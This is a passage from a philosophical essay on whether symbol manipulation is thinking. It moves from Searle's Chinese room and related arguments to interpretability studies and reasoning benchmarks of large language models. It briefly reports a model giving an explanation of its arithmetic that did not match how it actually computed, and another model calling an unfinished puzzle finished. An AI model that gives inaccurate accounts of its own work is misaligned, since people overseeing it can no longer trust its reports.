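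Searle had already considered a robot that would meet Rey's conditions and more. It has a computer in its head that simulates every synapse of a human brain, and it behaves just like a person. Searle agrees that we would find it irresistible to say the robot had beliefs if we knew nothing else about it. But if we learned that a man inside was shuffling meaningless symbols according to rules, we would regard the robot as an ingenious dummy, because we could explain its behaviour without mentioning beliefs.

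The same reasoning seems to apply to people. If neuroscientists could explain every movement of a woman's hand by the firing of her neurons, she would still have reached for the cup because she wanted tea. Searle thinks animals differ from the robot because we can see they have eyes, noses and skin like ours. These similarities are good evidence that dogs have beliefs, but their absence isn't good evidence that something has no beliefs. Searle himself says Martians with quite different brains might have beliefs. So his objection to the robot depends on the original Chinese room argument.

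A modest mind might also be too easy to have. If we drop the requirement of language so that cats qualify, some robot vacuum cleaners come close. They sense walls, build a map, work out where they are on it, and return to their charging stations when their batteries run low. Rey could accept that such a machine thinks a little. If he required richer goals or more complicated conclusions, he would need to say how much richer or more complicated, and amount would matter again, but only for systems already of the right kind.

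### Six cases compared

The table applies these criteria to six cases. The lookup table is Block's table of conversations. The weather supercomputer receives readings from weather stations, and the Chinese room receives only questions written on paper.

| Case | Organised like a known thinker | Several abilities working together | Symbols tied to things by sensing and acting | Rey's modest mind |
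|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | no verdict | no | no | no |
| Thermostat | no verdict | no | yes, in a very simple way | no |
| Lookup table | no verdict | only judging by its replies | no | no |
| Weather supercomputer | no verdict | no | it senses but doesn't act | no |
| Hand-run Chinese room | yes, if it copies a brain's organisation | depends on the program | no | no, because it can't perceive |
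| Cat | yes | yes | yes | yes, apart from language |

The cat passes every test, but this is only weak support for the tests, since hardly anyone would propose a criterion that excluded cats. It also isn't clear that cats manipulate symbols. If they don't, then something can think without symbols, and the example is little help in deciding which kinds of symbol manipulation count as thinking.

The criteria differ most on the Chinese room. The requirement of contact with the world excludes it whatever its program does, whereas Chalmers would say that it is conscious if the program reproduces the organisation of a brain in enough detail. McCarthy also thought that a program run by hand could understand. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), he compared the man who memorises the rules and the process he carries out to Mr. Hyde and Dr. Jekyll, who share a body. The man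 doesn't understand Chinese, but the process does if certain other conditions for understanding are met.

Yee's *Turing Machines and Semantic Symbol Processing* makes a similar point using the theory of computation. When a general-purpose computer runs a program for adding, the same hardware carries out two computations. One is reading and applying rules, which the computer does whatever program it is running. The other is the addition itself. The man in the Chinese room performs the first, so we can't conclude anything about the second from his ignorance of Chinese. Yee accepts that this shows only that something in the room *might* understand. To show that it does, we would have to trust the Turing test or know that the program does what the brains of Chinese speakers do.

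### Whether restriction keeps stones out

Anyone who requires several connected abilities for thinking, or all of Rey's conditions, can deny that calculators think without saying anything about stones, because a calculator has no goals and perceives nothing. Requiring only some contact with the world is less successful, since thermostats meet that requirement too.

Stones are harder to exclude. If labelling a stone's states as Putnam does were enough to make it run a program, its temperature at noon could count as the belief that there is a socket in the kitchen, and its temperature a minute later as the decision to go there. The restricted claim therefore also needs a rule for what counts as running a program, such as Chalmers's.

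Requiring a system's symbols to have contact with the world would exclude the stone. Somebody could label the stone's temperatures so that they matched a dog's comings and goings last Tuesday, but the dog didn't cause those temperatures, and they would have been the same if it had stayed at home. To meet the requirement, a robot's symbol for dogs has to respond to dogs. But the requirement doesn't restrict what happens between the robot's senses and its limbs, where it might simply look up a stored response to everything its camera could see. Excluding such a robot also requires a rule about how the system works inside.

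### Whether the restriction is arbitrary

A sceptic may suspect that people who wanted thinking to be symbol manipulation added these criteria only to avoid the embarrassing conclusion that calculators and stones think.

Yee compares thinking with addition. Some Turing machines add and others don't, and nobody finds that distinction arbitrary. The claim that minds are computations likewise implies only that some Turing machines could have minds. Scientists in other fields also distinguish kinds within a larger class. Chemists, for example, classify only a minority of compounds as acids.

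These examples show that a restriction can be reasonable, but each has a justification. The sceptic's complaint would be fair against a condition that did nothing except exclude stones. Mathematicians can define addition and check whether a machine's answers are correct. Chemists group acids together because they behave alike, for example by reacting with many metals to give off hydrogen. Rey can justify his conditions in a similar way, since they pick out systems whose behaviour we can explain by their beliefs and goals. Contact with the world also helps to explain how a symbol could mean dogs and not cats.

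Percy (2024), in *Are algorithms always arbitrary?*, makes a different objection, aimed at computational theories of consciousness. Even if we knew which algorithm produced consciousness, we would have to make three choices before we could say that a particular object was running it:

- where the system ends and its surroundings begin
- which of its features are the inputs and outputs
- what the states of those inputs and outputs stand for

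Percy argues that physics doesn't determine where an algorithm ends. In his example, a laptop displays a maths question, and a robot reads it, works out the answer and says it aloud. Someone who looks only at the laptop will say that its algorithm ends at the screen, but for a blind user who typed in the question, the algorithm continues until the robot speaks.

Percy thinks this creates a trilemma. Three claims make computational theories attractive: the algorithm makes a difference to what a system does, it can run on any suitable material, and only a modest number of things are conscious. He argues that the arbitrary choices put pressure on theorists to weaken at least one of these claims. For example, if every possible boundary counts, the laptop, the robot and the two together might each be conscious, along with many other overlapping systems. This is close to panpsychism. A theorist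 could reduce the number by counting only electrical signals, but then the same algorithm wouldn't produce consciousness in water pipes.

She also can't leave the choice to an observer, because then one person could change whether another was conscious just by looking at him differently. Percy thinks some complex algorithms may escape the trilemma, though no one has yet specified one that does, so he doesn't conclude that all such theories are false.

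Unclear boundaries are less of a problem for thinking. When a woman does a long sum on paper, we can say that she is thinking with the help of the paper, or that she and the paper work out the answer as one system. The choice between these descriptions seems to matter little, whereas it would matter a great deal whether the paper was part of something that could feel pain. The camera and motors of Rey's robot are also fairly natural inputs and outputs, and its history of contact with sockets helps to settle what its symbols mean. But a critic can still ask why its inputs begin at the camera and not at the lamp that lights the room.

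### Searle's view that no kind is enough

Restricting which symbol manipulation counts as thinking avoids the absurd consequence that calculators and stones think. But Searle can reply that the restriction doesn't show that anything left on the list thinks because of the symbols it manipulates. Suppose a man claims that he can turn lead into gold by heating it, and somebody objects that people often heat lead and none of it has become gold. If he then says that it takes a special kind of heating, which hardly anyone has tried, he avoids the objection but still hasn't produced any gold to support his claim.

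Searle accepts that machines can think. He says that people are machines, and that an artificial brain with neurons sufficiently like ours could obviously think. Other materials might work too. But he holds that anything that produces intentionality must have causal powers equal to the brain's, and that running a program doesn't provide them. The same program could run on water pipes or, as the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum showed, on a machine made of a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. Searle concludes that a brain must do more than run a program to produce thoughts.

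He also argues that a belief is defined by its content, meaning what would have to be the case for it to be true. The belief that it is raining has no particular shape, since people can express it with quite different sentences in different languages. A program is formal, meaning that it deals only with shapes, so adding another rule about shapes, however clever, won't provide content.

Searle compares a program that simulates understanding with one that simulates a rainstorm. Nobody expects the simulated storm to get anyone wet. A computer that simulates photosynthesis won't make sugar either, and Searle thinks intentionality depends on biology just as much as photosynthesis does.

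One reply is that a simulation sometimes is the real thing. If a laptop simulates a pocket calculator, its answers are as good as the calculator's, and a person can use them to pay her bills. So it matters whether thinking is more like raining or more like adding. Searle would say that neither machine is really adding, because neither knows that "4" means 4. But this objection assumes his view that a machine's symbols mean nothing to it, so it can't independently support that view.

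Chalmers also replies to Searle with a parody, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia. In the parody, recipes are purely formal and nothing formal is enough to make something crumbly, but cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe can't be enough to make a cake. The mistake is to forget that following a recipe is a physical process, as is running a program. Searle could answer that a recipe only works with the right ingredients. It calls for flour, and a cook who uses sand instead won't get a cake. A program runs equally well on silicon, water pipes or toilet paper, so if what it runs on matters to thinking, the program alone isn't enough.

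The robot reply and Rey's proposal avoid part of this criticism because they require perception and action as well as a program. But anyone who believes that the whole robot understands still has to explain why the ignorance of the man inside it doesn't matter. Yee's distinction between the two computations is one way to do this, but it only answers an objection and doesn't show that the robot understands.

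Searle's own account has a similar gap, because he doesn't say which of the brain's causal powers produce understanding. He regards it as an empirical question whether other materials could have those powers, like whether something other than chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. A chemist can test a new substance for photosynthesis by shining a light on it and checking whether it makes sugar. But if engineers built a brain out of a new material, Searle couldn't rely on its conversation to tell whether it understood anything, because he thinks a mindless program could produce the same conversation.

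## Large language models as a test of the three claims

Block's table of conversations would not fit in the universe, and the man in the Chinese room might need millions of years for each answer. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, already exist, and they too hold sensible conversations and do a vast amount of symbol manipulation. Researchers can therefore count their operations, compare big models with small ones, and change what happens inside them to see the effect.

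A language model receives a text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token that could come next. It selects one that scores well, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Most of the computation is multiplying and adding numbers. Some of these numbers encode the text, and the rest are the model's parameters. The parameters start out random, and training adjusts them in many small steps so that the model gets better at predicting text that people wrote. Its makers then train it further to give useful answers.

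### The work behind each token

The French company Mistral lets anyone download the parameters of its model Mistral Large 4. The model has 1.05 trillion parameters, but only 52 billion are active for any one token (Mistral, 2026). Each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so the model needs about 2 × 52 billion, or roughly 10¹¹, operations per token. At 100 tokens a second, it needs roughly 10¹³ operations a second. This estimate leaves out the computation for relating each token to earlier text, which grows as a conversation gets longer.

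A person doing these sums by hand, at one a second, would take about 3,300 years per token, but this isn't much work for a modern machine. The model's speed is about a hundredth of Sejnowski's estimate for the brain, and the supercomputer LineShine does over 2,000 times as many operations a second as the model, even in the slower of its two 64-bit tests. If speed made a system think, a supercomputer forecasting the weather would have a far better claim to thinking than a language model. A data centre may run thousands of conversations at once, which raises the total number of operations, but the conversations are as separate as unconnected calculators.

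### The same network before training

Language models may still look like good evidence for the threshold claim, because they gained many of their abilities as their makers built larger models. Removing the training while keeping the amount of symbol manipulation the same would test this.

If Mistral's engineers had stopped just before training began, the network would have 1.05 trillion random parameters. It would still do 10¹¹ operations per token, because multiplying by a random number takes as much work as multiplying by a well-chosen one. But it would respond to any question, such as what the capital of France is, with a jumble of word fragments.

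An untrained network is a better counterexample to the threshold claim than a calculator that never stops, because it performs as many steps as a trained network, and those steps affect one another through the same connections. A defender of the claim could object that the calculator's steps are all alike and barely affect one another.

She might reply that training takes an enormous number of operations, and that these should count towards the total. But a downloaded copy of the trained model has performed none of those operations, and it answers as well as the original. Training the network on random strings of letters would also take as many operations as training it on books and websites, and the network still couldn't answer questions about France.

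Shuffling the parameters of a trained model would similarly make it produce gibberish, even though it would still contain exactly the same numbers. So the working model differs from the shuffled one in how its parameters are arranged. According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a post by Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, models learn their own strategies for solving problems during training, and even their developers don't understand most of these strategies.

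Size matters because a small network has no room for many of these strategies. This is close to Newell and Simon's claim that a large enough physical symbol system can be organised to show intelligence. It supports the restricted claim with a minimum size added, but not the idea that any symbol manipulation amounts to thinking once there is enough of it.

### What counts as a symbol in a language model

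On a digital chip, tokens and parameters are strings of 0s and 1s, and the chip changes them by rules that depend only on their form. In this sense, a language model manipulates symbols just as a calculator does. Under the unrestricted claim, the model therefore thinks, but so does the same network before training.

It is less clear that a language model manipulates symbols for *concepts*. In a traditional AI program, a programmer could point to the token that stood for dogs and the rule that all dogs are animals. In a language model, anything corresponding to the concept of a dog is a pattern across many numbers, and most of the model's units take part in several unrelated patterns. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for "features", patterns that respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. They admit that their notion of a feature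 is still fuzzy. A feature can also be more or less active, unlike a binary digit, which is either 0 or 1.

Yet some of these patterns behave rather like symbols. In an experiment reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Wes Gurnee and other researchers at Anthropic filled the gap in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with a blend of the codes for two countries. A model processes each token in a series of stages, or layers. In the early layers, the activity varied smoothly with the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through, it settled on one country or the other, with little in between.

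The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache assessed these results at Anthropic's invitation in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). They noticed that the activity was "spiky", which they would expect from a continuous system that imitates discrete symbols. They believe the human brain does something similar when it handles language and mathematics. If they are right, requiring symbols at the level of concepts might not separate language models from people.

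### How a model adds two numbers

In the tracing work at Anthropic, Lindsey and his colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, works out 36 + 59, an example we can compare directly with a pocket calculator. Using a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, they built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million features and traced which features activated which others. To check such results, they suppressed or replaced features in the real model and looked at how its answers changed.

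A calculator typically adds in binary, carrying from column to column, but Claude 3.5 Haiku adds without carrying. One group of features estimates the answer at about 92. Another group processes only the final digits, using the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. It had learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and had learned separately how to add. We therefore can't treat a model's account of its own thinking as a record of what it did. But this doesn't show that it wasn't thinking, since people also invent explanations of their own mental processes and sincerely believe them, as Dehaene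 and Naccache point out.

Hauser argued that his pocket calculator adds in the same sense as a person who uses the same steps. By that standard the calculator does better than the language model, because its column addition with carrying is much closer to what a person does on paper. The important difference is that the model can also use its addition when it hasn't been given an arithmetic problem. The same feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was active when the model had to predict the year of publication in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volumes count up yearly from 1959, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998.

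In this case the model had to pick out the numbers to add from a list of references, rather than being given a sum. Lindsey and colleagues don't yet know how it does this. They also warn that their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even those explanations capture only a small part of what happens in the model.

### A workspace for intermediate results

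If a thinker's abilities have to work together, they need some way to share their results. According to global workspace theory, the human brain does this through a shared workspace. Many specialised processes run at once without our awareness. A few of their results enter the workspace, where all the other processes can use them, and these are the results a person can report and reason about.

Gurnee and his colleagues looked for something similar in Claude. For each token in the model's vocabulary, they found the pattern of internal activity that, averaged over a thousand prompts, made the model more likely to produce that token now or later. They call these patterns the J-space. The J-space contains things the model could easily mention, whether or not it does. About 25 of the patterns are active at a time, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

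In one test, the model had to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it was active in the J-space. When the researchers swapped it for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this with 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step. The swap produced the answer that fitted the new step 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in two larger models, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

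Other experiments tested whether different processes could use the same pattern. Swapping the pattern for France with the one for China could change the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers made it twice as strong. It failed most often when the original concept was weakly present in the J-space.

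More routine abilities don't seem to depend on the J-space. When asked to name an author who wrote in the language of a Spanish passage, the model named Gabriel García Márquez. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, it named Victor Hugo instead. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish despite the swap. The model could also still judge whether a review was positive after the researchers suppressed the most active J-space patterns, while the most drastic suppression reduced its success on two-step questions almost to zero.

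A pocket calculator also stores intermediate results, so storing them can't be enough for thinking. But a calculator can use a stored 9 only in further arithmetic, whereas Claude can use "France" to answer questions about languages or maps. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory of the brain's workspace, find it significant that the J-space emerged because it was useful, without anyone designing it. This again suggests that training produced a particular organisation. They also list differences from the brain. For example, activity in the brain's workspace can sustain itself in loops, while in Claude the activity for each token passes through the layers only once.

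In the same collection, the philosophers and researchers Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long are more cautious about whether this is a workspace. They find strong evidence that some of Claude's representations are available for reporting and reasoning, but are less sure that these form a single system. Some might be useful for arithmetic and others for creative writing, with little influence on each other. The search method selects patterns for their effect on the model's later output, so it isn't surprising that they have wide effects.

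### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

While the results so far come from tasks that models can do, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, examines where they fail. The researchers tested reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer, on four puzzles that could be made gradually harder. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 3 disks need 7 moves and 10 need 1,023.

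Each model made 25 attempts at each level of difficulty, with up to 64,000 tokens for an answer in most cases. On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. On harder ones the reasoning models did better, but beyond a certain level of difficulty every model's accuracy fell to zero. Near that level the reasoning models began to write fewer intermediate steps, though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them a procedure for solving the puzzle didn't help. Shojaee and her colleagues concluded that the models lack a general ability to solve such problems.

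*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) attributes the models' failures to the tests. Its human author says Claude Opus wrote much of it. A model that has to type out every move may run out of space, and some of the puzzles had no solution. In a puzzle about pairs of people crossing a river, six or more pairs can't get across safely in a boat that holds three. The comment adds that the length of a solution is a poor measure of difficulty, since the Tower of Hanoi needs many moves but each is easy to find.

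*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) avoided these problems by using only the Tower of Hanoi, which always has a solution, and stopping at 8 disks, which need 255 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 still failed at roughly 7 or 8 disks. In *BeyondBench* (2025), a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, failed with 7 disks. It made 22 correct moves and then put disk 5 on top of disk 3. It kept making illegal moves until move 63, when its output described the puzzle as finished, though solving it takes at least 127 moves.

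So at least some of these failures were real. But they are weaker evidence about thinking, because a program a few lines long can solve the Tower of Hanoi with any number of disks, and hardly anyone would call it a better thinker than Claude. A person who had to dictate 1,023 moves from memory would probably make a mistake too. Failing at long, exact procedures is a reason to doubt that a model can follow rules reliably, as a calculator can.

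Mistakes on short questions are more revealing. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested models on 149 puzzles that resemble well-known ones, to see whether they would reason or repeat a familiar answer. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 89, while its ordinary model GPT-4o solved 44. Claude Sonnet 4 did better overall than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model used as its non-reasoning counterpart. But the older model solved 25 puzzles that Sonnet 4 got wrong, so writing out more steps doesn't always lead to better answers.

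Later models have improved a lot on such questions. *BrainBench* (2026) includes questions with an unstated physical constraint, such as the need to take the car to a car wash. GPT-4o mini got none of these right, while Claude Opus 4.6 got 73 per cent. Bigger or more elaborate models didn't always score higher. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had the best score on questions about things seen from the wrong viewpoint. On questions about negations and exceptions, GPT-4o mini scored highest, with 73 per cent, and GPT-5.4 scored lowest, with 47 per cent, despite using extra reasoning steps. All the models' scores are whole numbers of fifteenths, so the samples seem to have been small, and four more correct answers would have closed that gap.

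### Arguments about thought and belief

In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that language models have beliefs, knowledge and intentions in the full sense. They start from ordinary observations, for example that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions. They say that something that answers a question knows the answer, and something that knows a fact believes it. They reject the objection that a model is "just" predicting words, because a low-level description of a system can be true without ruling out a higher-level one. A person's brain, for example, can be described as cells exchanging signals even though the person has beliefs.

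They are right about low-level descriptions, but their argument would count too many things as having beliefs. Block's table of conversations would also answer questions and make suggestions, yet many people who accept that computers can think deny that the table believes anything. The experiments on Claude's internal steps are better evidence than its conversation because they show that it reaches answers differently from a table of ready-made replies.

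On the other side, the philosophers Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang argue that thinkers are by nature rational, which means they respond correctly to their evidence. They say ChatGPT doesn't do this, and so doesn't think. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, who suggested that language models might think only by association, reply that thinking needn't be rational, because one thought can simply bring another to mind, as "salt" may bring up "pepper".

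When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21, then 42, then 49 became prominent in its J-space, each in a later layer. Association could explain an answer to a question about a spider's legs, but it is hard to see how association alone would produce the right intermediate results in the right order. This is a reason to doubt that everything Claude does is association, though it doesn't show that Claude is rational in general.

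Searle's objection applies to language models as much as to any other program, since a man could do all the multiplications by hand without understanding the conversation. The experiments show that a pattern labelled "spider" affects later patterns and the final answer, but Searle could accept this and still deny that the pattern means spiders to the model. The experiments are more relevant for people who think that meaning depends partly on how a system uses its symbols.

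The American cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter takes a very different view in a 2026 essay that Dehaene and Naccache quote. He says that when words behave enough like the things they stand for, they refer to those things, and there is thinking behind them. He adds that wherever there is thinking, there is consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache are sympathetic, but warn that judging by words alone risks reading too much into them.

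Hofstadter's step from thinking to consciousness needs a separate argument. Block distinguished access consciousness, which is having information available for reasoning, speaking and acting, from phenomenal consciousness, which is having experiences. The evidence from the J-space is about access, which is much closer to thinking than experience is. Gurnee and his colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences, and Butlin and his co-authors remain very uncertain about it. Dehaene and Naccache doubt that any further question remains once we fully understand access.

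Even a model's descriptions of its own experience don't settle whether it is conscious. When the researchers suppressed part of the J-space, Claude described its stream of consciousness in a flatter, more mechanical way. But it also wrote more flatly about the feelings of an imaginary person opening a letter from someone they hadn't heard from in years. The J-space seems to help Claude write about experience, whether its own or someone else's, and an unconscious system might also be able to do that.

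### How the models do on the proposed criteria

The table compares a trained language model with an untrained network of the same size and a pocket calculator.

| | Pocket calculator | Untrained network | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | few per sum | about 10¹¹ per token | about 10¹¹ per token |
| Organised like a known thinker | no verdict | no verdict | no verdict |
| Several abilities working together | no | no | yes, to a large extent |
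| Symbols tied to things by sensing and acting | no | no | no with text alone, disputed with cameras and tools |
| Rey's modest mind | no | no | undecided |

Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons with chips can't settle the question for language models, because they don't copy a brain in the detail it requires. Even a model with a workspace roughly like the human one would resemble a brain only distantly.

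The models do best on the requirement of connected abilities. They can use what they know about a country to answer questions about its language, and can use addition to work out a journal's date. A critic can still ask whether these abilities are *mental*, as with those of an operating system, but drawing conclusions and answering questions are much more like mental abilities than managing a screen is.

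Contact with the world is harder to assess. A model trained only on text is connected to dogs through people who had seen them and wrote about them, much as a modern reader is connected to Julius Caesar, except that the reader has met other people and the model has not. In his address on sensory grounding, Chalmers argued that a being without senses could still think. Dehaene and Naccache mention a model that learned chess only from written lists of moves yet developed an internal map of the board. But a written description of a dog leaves out a great deal, whereas a list of moves records everything that happens in a chess game. Many newer models, including Mistral Large 4, also take in images, and some control other software. Harnad would still ask whether they can recognise and handle real objects as well as people do.

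Language models meet some of Rey's conditions. They use natural language and draw conclusions, and those that process images have a limited form of perception. The difficult condition is that a system must make decisions based on its goals. In one of Gurnee's experiments, Claude read a prompt in which it had a history of choosing option A and the latest result had made it either happy or sad. The prompt instructed it to consider whether to repeat or switch. The word that fit the feeling, "repeat" or "switch", became active in the J-space, and exchanging the two reversed Claude's choice. So Claude formed something like a decision and acted on it, but the prompt supplied the feelings on which the decision was based. It is still unclear whether Claude has any goals of its own that would explain its choices when nobody tells it what to care about.
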